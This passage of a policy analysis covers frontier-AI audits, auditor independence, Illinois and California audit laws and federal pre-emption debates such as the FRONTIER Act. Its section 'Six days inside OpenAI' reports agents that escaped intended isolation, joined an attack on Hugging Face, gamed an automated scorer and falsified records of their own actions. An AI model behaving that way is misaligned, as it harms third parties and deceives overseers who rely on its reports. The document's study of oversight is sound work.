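The paper's "minimalist" review uses only structural evidence, and would probably have missed the breach entirely.

Next, the reviewer has to make the promises measurable. One method is to grade each promise as written, which takes little work but leaves a phrase like "appropriate safeguards" open to almost any reading. Another is to list specific controls and test a random sample of them. A promise to add safeguards before release might become three controls: the testing team records every result with a date, a named officer compares it with the threshold, and nobody can release the model without that officer's signature. The reviewer can answer yes or no to each. But a company could perform every step on paper while the officer signs whatever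 the executives want. A third method is to grade how well developed each process is, usually on five levels.

An audit finding matters little unless the company has to act on it. The company could continue as before, or delay certain releases until it complies in key areas or in all of them. Even the "comprehensive" version that Homewood and colleagues describe requires compliance only in key areas, and it happens once a year. An annual review might have reached the invented company ten months after the model's release. A review triggered automatically by a dangerous test result would have been far more useful.

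The company also decides whether to publish a detailed report, a summary, only the fact that a review took place, or nothing. Confidentiality can make staff and managers more open with the reviewer, but outsiders learn nothing and the company has less reason to fix what the reviewer found. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the reviewer write any public summary, to reduce bias.

Staff may still withhold information from auditors for the same reasons that deter them from reporting to the state. If a release would raise the value of everyone's equity, the whole team has a reason to stay quiet. Private interviews and anonymous surveys help, and Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. But California's whistleblower laws do not list private auditors among the people employees can safely report to, so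 a tester who told an auditor about the pathogen result might have weaker protection than one who told the attorney general. Legislators could fix this with a one-line amendment adding auditors to the list.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit could involve anything from an afternoon reviewing the organisation chart to months examining logs, so readers learn very little from the word "audited". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute and others, therefore defines four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The proposal also recommends that auditors examine the whole organisation and keep checking as risks change.

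A common scale would make it harder for a company to present a light check as a thorough one. It would work only if someone other than the company decided which level an audit had reached.

### When the company picks and pays its auditor

An auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to be lenient. Suppose a developer pays an auditor $2 million a year, the auditor hopes to keep the contract for five more years, and a harsh report would have a 50% chance of ending it. Honesty then costs the auditor $5 million in expected fees. If a misleadingly lenient report has a 5% chance of being discovered, discovery would have to cost the auditor more than $100 million for honesty to be more profitable. If a second team re-examined one audit in five and always caught misleading reports, $25 million would be enough.

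Damage to an auditor's reputation can be part of that penalty, as the collapse of Arthur Andersen showed. But there are few frontier developers, so losing one as a client would badly hurt a specialist auditor. Homewood and colleagues add that an auditor may have a further conflict of interest if it sells the same company other services, such as model evaluations. Their suggestion of adding an evaluation organisation to the audit team could create this conflict, because the organisations that know a developer's models best have often worked for it.

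### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to reduce this conflict comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. An audit firm could work for a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that auditors often invented readings.

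Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly moved 233 of them to the new system, which made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, so the plant could not bargain or withhold payment.
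3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those of the engineers.

The researchers also sent engineers to a sample of the other plants to check how accurate ordinary audits were. Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For particulate matter, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit when the true figure was 59%, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. Therefore, at least 56% of the plants reported as within this limit were over it.

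Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Auditors who worked in both groups at once reported more truthfully at the plants in the new system, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in 2015.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed, though Duflo and colleagues found some weaker evidence that the accuracy payments helped on their own. It also covered only one industry in one state, and some of the changes would suit AI better than others.

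Central payment should transfer most easily. Illinois will charge large developers fees under its new AI law, and a state could collect the cost of audits the same way. Random assignment is harder with so few qualified auditors, but even a random choice among three would stop a company from shopping for a lenient one. A second team could repeat a sample of an auditor's tests if the company were required to keep the tested version of the model and the logs.

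Paying auditors for accuracy would be the hardest to copy, because nobody can measure whether a safety framework is adequate the way an engineer can measure emissions from a chimney. It might work for factual questions, such as whether the company ran a test on the date it claimed.

The fall in pollution probably also depended on the regulator's power to punish. In the year before the evaluation, it had temporarily cut off water or electricity at almost 10% of plants, and it reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, so plants had good reason to clean up once the regulator could trust the readings. An honest audit of an AI developer would have less effect if the official who received it could only impose a small fine.

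### What Illinois and California enacted

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill had passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Two months later, California passed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate who may audit AI but don't require any developer to be audited.

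| | Illinois, SB 315 | California, SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Every large frontier developer, each year from 2028 | Nobody; SB 813's framework is voluntary |
| Who approves auditors | Nobody; the law sets general standards of competence and independence | A state agency certifies verification organisations under SB 813; AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors |
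| Who chooses and pays | The developer | Presumably the company that wants the assessment |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days | Official summaries mention no duty to publish an assessment |
| Legal benefit of passing | None in the audit clause | None in the official summaries |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. Their report must describe any material departures from the rules, assess the company's internal controls, and list the evidence they examined and their conflicts of interest. Readers can therefore tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, unless the company redacts those passages.

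The Illinois law does less to make auditors independent. It bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. But the developer can still hire a different firm the following year. Gujarat's rules threatened to decertify dishonest auditors, yet most auditors there still misreported particulate pollution. Nobody certifies auditors in Illinois, so they can't be threatened with losing certification.

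The auditor also reports to the developer, which then sends the state a redacted copy. Under the access clause, the attorney general can get only a redacted report on request, though an investigation might obtain the rest. A better rule would have the auditor send the full report directly to the state.

The audit covers only the section of the Act that requires developers to publish and follow a framework, release transparency reports and avoid misleading statements. Other sections contain the duties to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, so an auditor need not check those duties except where the framework covers them. Most importantly, the audit checks only compliance, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year, although the assessment of its internal controls might reflect badly on it.

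Passing an audit might still help a developer in court, because the Act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a clean audit would be useful evidence of both. Under the version of section 17 in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), developers may comply with a federal law instead of Illinois's own rules, but only if that law requires equivalent audits.

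California has taken the opposite approach. SB 813 sets requirements for the expertise, methods and independence of verification organisations, and creates working groups to identify safety standards, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the senator's website, reports that the state has until 1 January 2028 to certify the organisations. CIO Dive describes AB 1405's registry as setting standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. Early drafts of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. This would have encouraged more companies to seek certification, but also rewarded them for choosing the most lenient certifier.

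The two states' laws could work well together. Illinois audits begin on the day of California's deadline, so Illinois could amend its law to accept only auditors that California has certified.

### Six days inside OpenAI

The Hugging Face attack led to the most detailed outside investigation of an AI developer so far. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and published their findings on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

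The agents were taking a hacking test in which perhaps 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fake a pass. Some also learned to falsify the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified commands. The falsifications that investigators found were obvious, small-scale trials, but the investigators could not rule out subtler tampering. This is a new problem for auditors, who normally worry that a company, rather than its product, has altered the records.

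| Access | What the investigators got | What they didn't get |
|---|---|---|
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and 1.2 million message-board entries | Direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Models | Free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the agents | Use of the internal model behind the other 95% |
| Staff | Conversations with nine researchers | |
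| Questions | Seven agreed questions about the agents' conduct | OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned fixes, and how training produced the behaviour |
| Publication | Their own report, with a statement on redactions | A free hand; OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond the scope and terms of the inquiry |

OpenAI had planned for only two days. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. On a later visit the investigators received 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board. To check for gaps, they traced 100 random messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity. The extra visits led them to revise their report significantly. An auditor who accepted the first set of files and left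 on schedule would have understood the attack much less well.

There was so much material that the investigators had to rely on AI to read it. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, with about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free. They warn that the model made mistakes, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and might have lied. They took no payment from OpenAI, but they could hardly have done the work without its credits and goodwill.

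The investigation produced a valuable account of what the agents did, but the investigators did not examine whether OpenAI had followed its safety framework, so it was not a compliance review. OpenAI published its own report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the same day, and the investigators had not checked its claims. METR has said that a full inquiry, including into the causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

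### Evaluators who stay

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. This would fix the timing problem of annual reviews, because evaluators could see test results as they arrive. In the hypothetical case, an evaluator with this access could have objected during the three weeks before release.

So far both companies have limited that access. Anthropic excludes some categories of information, and OpenAI gives the four assessors it named in November access that it sets separately for each evaluation. In early December, both arrangements were too new to show whether an evaluator could change a company's decision.

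The pledges are voluntary, so either company could narrow the access after an unwelcome finding. A contract could make that harder by setting a fixed term and letting evaluators say publicly if the company cut them off. Evaluators may also become less impartial during long placements. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Rotating evaluators regularly would help, though each new one would need time to learn how the company works.

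### Too few auditors, too many secrets

Demand for auditors is about to rise sharply. The six signatories of the White House accord are each due to hire an auditor by the end of December 2026, and the Illinois audits follow in 2028. Homewood and colleagues warn that evaluation organisations have limited capacity, and that the Big Four may find the market too small to enter. These constraints are a good reason to begin with compliance audits, because accountants can do much of that work with help from a few technical experts. Postponing all audits would be harder to justify on these grounds, since few firms will train specialists for work that nobody has to buy.

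Every auditor is another person who could leak or lose secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce the risk by keeping files in a supervised reading room and recording who opens them. Illinois lets developers go further and restrict note-taking. This restriction is sensible for model weights, but an auditor without notes will struggle to defend a finding that the company disputes.

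The more serious danger is false reassurance. Let b be the share of developers that seriously break their frameworks in a year, and d the chance that an audit detects it. If auditors never accuse an innocent company, the chance that a company that passes has nonetheless broken its framework is

b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)].

If b is 20% and d is 60%, the chance is about 9%, so a clean report is useful. If d is only 10%, the chance is 18%, almost the same as with no audit. A reader who doesn't know d can't tell these situations apart, and may trust the company more in both. But people tend to work more carefully when they expect an audit, so even a weak one may lower b.

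### Measuring what audits catch

The monitoring weakness that METR and Redwood found in their pilot review of OpenAI is some evidence that outsiders notice problems a developer has missed. But after any audit, a company can claim that it already knew about the problems found. To test that claim, the company could give a regulator a sealed list of its known problems before the audit began. The useful figure would be the number of serious audit findings missing from that list.

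Two teams working separately could also estimate how many problems both had missed. If one finds 12 problems, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the teams found 16, so about four remain unfound. The true number would be higher if some problems were hard for any auditor to see, for instance because the company withheld the same files from both teams.

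A regulator could test auditors more directly by planting problems. With the agreement of a few executives, it could remove a safety test from a company's records or alter an approval date, then see whether the auditor reported it. Doing this at random across companies and auditors would measure d for breaches of that kind. It would also give auditors a reason to look hard, because any gap they found might be one the regulator already knew about.

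## Should federal law replace state law?

Congress could override the state laws behind Illinois's audits, California's incident reports and New York's new AI office. Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also forbid states to regulate a subject at all. Lawyers call this pre-emption. The main bipartisan proposals of 2026 all included some form of it.

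### Ceilings and floors

A federal ceiling voids state rules that are stricter than the federal one. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states demand more, as the federal minimum wage does. Suppose Congress gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident:

| State's own deadline | Deadline under a federal ceiling | Deadline under a federal floor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 hours | 72 hours |
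| 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| 24 hours | 72 hours | 24 hours |

Under a federal ceiling, developers follow the federal rule even if their state's rule is stricter, whereas under a federal floor they follow the stricter of the two. A ceiling therefore weakens the law wherever the state rule is stricter. The extreme case would be for Congress to bar states from requiring audits while requiring none itself. Illinois developers could then decide whether to hire an auditor, and any promise to do so would again be a voluntary commitment. A federal duty that is vague, or that only an unwilling official can enforce, would have nearly the same effect.

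American mortgage lending shows a risk of overriding state law. In 2004 the federal agency that supervises national banks declared that many state laws against predatory lending did not apply to those banks. The agency still supervised them, but its rules were looser. A 2012 study by Lei Ding and colleagues found that some kinds of loan from those banks then became relatively more likely to default in states with strong laws.

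The first big attempt to pre-empt state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium that would have put almost no federal rules in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill in July 2025, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones.

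An executive order can't void a state law, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has argued. But lawsuits may still pressure states. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC said the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements.

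### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is the House bill closest to a national rule. Crowell & Moring say it was introduced in June 2026, but the legislative record in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) gives 23 July. The confusion probably comes from an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which the two released in June. That draft would have frozen state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

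The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier has all the duties of the one below it.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report with each new model; incident reports |
| Large | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Published safety framework; yearly compliance audit; regular summaries of risk from internal use |
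| Very large | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Continuing review by a licensed body, with a report at least every six months |

The $50 million revenue threshold would cover laboratories that spend heavily but have too little revenue to meet the $500 million threshold for SB 53's heavier duties.

A large developer's yearly audit closely resembles the one in Illinois. It checks whether the company followed its own framework, and the auditor needs no licence. The licensed bodies that review very large developers have the harder job of judging whether the framework is good enough. They send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the company can't edit it first. The developer still picks its reviewer, but the department must revoke a reviewer's licence if a model it verified fails to keep risk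 acceptable, unless the reviewer had warned of the problem and the developer hadn't fixed it.

The bill counts risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The company with the weak framework could pass this test if its model was so useful to millions of people that the benefits outweighed a small chance of sixty deaths. It could pass even though two months of work on safeguards might have prevented those deaths. A better test would also account for whether the developer had skipped a reasonable precaution. The bill doesn't require developers to make the changes a reviewer recommends, though the department's rules could.

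Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department once they had good reason to believe it had happened. Losing control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt, whereas SB 53 requires death or bodily injury. The hack of Hugging Face would therefore probably have qualified, with a deadline of about 23 July. Fines for breaking the reporting and transparency rules would run up to $1 million, and each day would count as a new violation, so a 60-day failure could cost $60 million.

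**Emergency orders.** The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use in these steps:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary decision that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer gets a chance to respond and fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. A provisional order takes effect for up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must then decide within 30 days.
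3. The secretary can issue a final order for 90 days, with written reasons, and can renew it after making a fresh finding.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully did so could go to prison for up to ten years. In the invented pathogen case, the secretary could have stopped the release within the three weeks available if someone had reported the test result. But *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes such orders as the only way any federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. If the secretary refused to act, no other federal agency could do so on those grounds.

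### What section 9(b) would void

Under Section 9(b) of the bill, no state may "adopt or enforce" a law imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. States could still enforce laws that don't single out AI developers. They could also protect children, regulate the people and businesses that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases.

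On the most natural reading, this would void the central duties in SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law. The word "new" leaves some doubt, because California could argue that SB 53 predates the federal bill and so imposes nothing new. Developers would reply that a ban on enforcement makes little sense unless it covers existing laws. California's lawsuit against OpenAI should survive, because it relies on an unfair competition law that applies to every business.

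SB 53's ban on retaliation would probably remain in force too, since none of the three areas concerns employment. The bill would not protect employees in other states. The June draft had a section protecting whistleblowers, but the July bill omits it and would leave their protection to the states or to a separate law such as the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

The federal duties are mostly stronger than California's. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whereas SB 53 lists topics and leaves the content to the developer. But the federal bill is weaker on false statements. It penalises them only in registration statements, in the reports that very large developers file after a licensed review, and, if the developer knew they were inaccurate or misleading, in transparency reports. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer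 makes them.

The bill also has a timing problem. Section 9 would take effect as soon as the president signed the bill, but existing large developers would then have a year to publish a federal framework and hire a compliance auditor. The department would have six months to set up a channel for incident reports, and the licensed reviews would start up to a year after it licensed the first reviewer. If Section 9 voids existing state laws, developers could go for months with neither a state nor a federal duty to follow a published framework. Congress could close the gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement began.

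### Trahan's revision

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released an outline that changed the ceiling to "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the bill does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico's report that the new version would also expand incident reporting. It would add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by 29 November.

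The federal bill will have to specify how to decide which of two laws protects people more. Suppose a state requires incident reports within 24 hours, but only when somebody has been hurt. Its deadline is stricter than the federal bill's 72 hours, but its definition of an incident is narrower. If a judge compared the laws as a whole, the state might lose its shorter deadline. Comparing one duty at a time would keep that deadline for injuries and apply the federal one to all other incidents, which seems closer to the purpose of a federal floor.

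A floor need not mean duplicate paperwork, because a state can accept compliance with an equivalent federal law, as Illinois plans to do.

### Anthropic's draft and the Senate talks

Anthropic has sent members of Congress an early, private draft of its own bill, which *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) summarises. Senate negotiators were working on a third proposal in September. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) relays its terms from Reuters' unnamed sources.

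| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft | Senate talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Three tiers, by computing power, revenue and spending | Developers of very large models with over $500 million a year in AI revenue or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Developers of the most advanced models |
| Outside checks | Compliance auditors; licensed reviewers for the largest developers | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | In dispute |
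| Warning of imminent danger | Licensed reviewer has 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary | Registered evaluator has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department | Not public |
| Stopping a model | Commerce secretary issues an order | Commerce Department must ask a federal judge in Washington | Government could block a release; the company could go to court |
| Whistleblowers | No provision | Protected | Not public |
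| State law | Overridden in three areas | Some laws overridden in the same three areas | AI laws overridden; extent not public |

The revenue and spending thresholds in Anthropic's column come from its June framework, which left open whether an agency should be able to stop a release on its own. The draft bill leaves that decision to a court. Having a judge decide would make it harder for an administration to punish a company it disliked. But the department would have to prepare a case and win it before a release that might be days away, and no other federal agency could suspend the model in the meantime.

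The power to block that Anthropic proposes is also narrower. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A model that could help someone make enough nerve agent to kill hundreds of people would apparently not qualify, though the FRONTIER Act covers chemical weapons.

The Senate negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their bill would have given developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Such a duty could apply to the company with the weak framework, even though it broke no disclosure rule.

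*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill the following week. By the end of the month, the talks had stalled. Cruz said "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and ruled out committee action before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The main publicly reported dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models. That disagreement probably contributed to the stall, but none of the negotiators has said it was the only cause.

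Opponents also blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board. A board that only investigated incidents would raise fewer questions about state law than these proposals do. The National Transportation Safety Board, for example, investigates plane crashes and recommends changes, but it can't impose rules on airlines.

### Utah's attempt

The White House can help stop a state law without any pre-emption, as it did in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who once worked at Google, proposed HB 286 in 2026. It used SB 53's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The bill would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. Those with popular chatbots that minors were likely to use would also have had to publish a child protection plan. The bill would have let whistleblowers sue.

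A Utah House committee approved HB 286 without dissent, but on 12 February the White House wrote to the state senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill died in the Utah Senate. In June its sponsor, Fiefia, beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, so opposing the White House on AI evidently did not turn Republican voters against him. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he had withdrawn the bill and plans to reintroduce it in the coming session.

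Section 9(b) would block most of Utah's revived bill, except the child protection plan and probably the whistleblowers' right to sue. Trahan's floor might not preserve much more of it, because its 15-day deadline is weaker than the federal 72-hour deadline. But Utah currently has no frontier law, so its residents would gain from the federal duties under either version.

### The case for one national rule

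A model released in San Francisco is immediately available in Salt Lake City, and the victims of an engineered pathogen could live anywhere. Even Fiefia told a panel in December that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states handle matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety. If a company builds one product for the whole country, the strictest large state also tends to set the rules for everyone, including people who can't vote there.

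The federal government has better access to the relevant expertise than the states do. The Commerce Department employs AI safety researchers, and federal agencies hold classified weapons information that state offices can't easily obtain. Few states could hire a team able to judge a biological test result, and it would be wasteful for all fifty to try.

Supporters also want to avoid the cost of conflicting rules. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, says the bill would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI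 adoption. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions and covers state AI laws generally.

The patchwork of state laws is much smaller for frontier safety. California, New York and Illinois have similar laws aimed at companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford the paperwork for all three. Matt Schruers, who leads the CCIA, told the December panel that small businesses suffer most from inconsistent requirements, and cited laws that demand age checks while restricting the data needed to do them. Those problems are a good reason to harmonise age-verification rules, but they do little to justify voiding an audit law that applies only to the largest developers.

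### The case for leaving states free

Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", and the FRONTIER Act is good evidence for his claim. Its definition of catastrophic risk follows SB 53 closely, its compliance audit resembles the Illinois one, and its 72-hour deadline matches New York's. Without those laws, Congress would have had less to copy. States are imperfect laboratories because developers usually change their conduct everywhere at once, which leaves researchers without an unaffected group for comparison. But states can still find out which definitions miss important incidents, as California did in 2026.

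States have also acted faster than Congress. California passed SB 53 a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047, while Congress had still not passed a frontier safety law by early December 2026. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's three-year freeze, and Fiefia called three years "a lifetime in AI". The July bill has no expiry date, so its pre-emption would last until Congress changed it. If models began to pose a new kind of danger, a state could not require developers to disclose it, even if Congress was deadlocked.

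The strongest worry is that a federal official might have the power to act and not use it. Only the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order, and the secretary serves a president who has promised never to stifle the industry. As a safeguard, the bill would let state attorneys general opt in to receive the federal reports and sue over many violations. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait, so a weak federal lawsuit could delay a stronger state one.

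Alan Butler, EPIC's director, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts. That would preserve most of the benefit of a national rule. A developer can meet both a 24-hour deadline and a 72-hour deadline by reporting within 24 hours, so the two rules don't directly conflict. A federal ceiling on state rules is easier to defend where states impose incompatible requirements, or where a state would have to handle secrets it can't protect.

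Some people who distrusted the June draft think the sponsors can reach a reasonable compromise. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Nat Purser, whose institute wants mandatory audits, also had concerns about the draft, but in a statement published by Capitol Releases she called the July bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" and praised its narrower pre-emption and its audits.

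### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, which means about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if everyone voted. Any new law therefore has to be acceptable to either the president or many Republicans in Congress.

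That puts Republicans in a strong position to ask for a ceiling. Democrats could agree to one in exchange for stronger audits, whistleblower protection and a power to stop dangerous models, but they would then depend on the administration to enforce the law. A floor would be less risky for Democrats but would offer the industry less.

AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers had not agreed on pre-emption or on whether to create a Senate committee for AI. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will join the House in January. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

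State legislatures may act sooner. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and Fiefia is taking his bill to the Utah Senate. Each new state law would give the industry another reason to want a single federal rule, and Congress would have to decide whether to preserve or override that law's protections.
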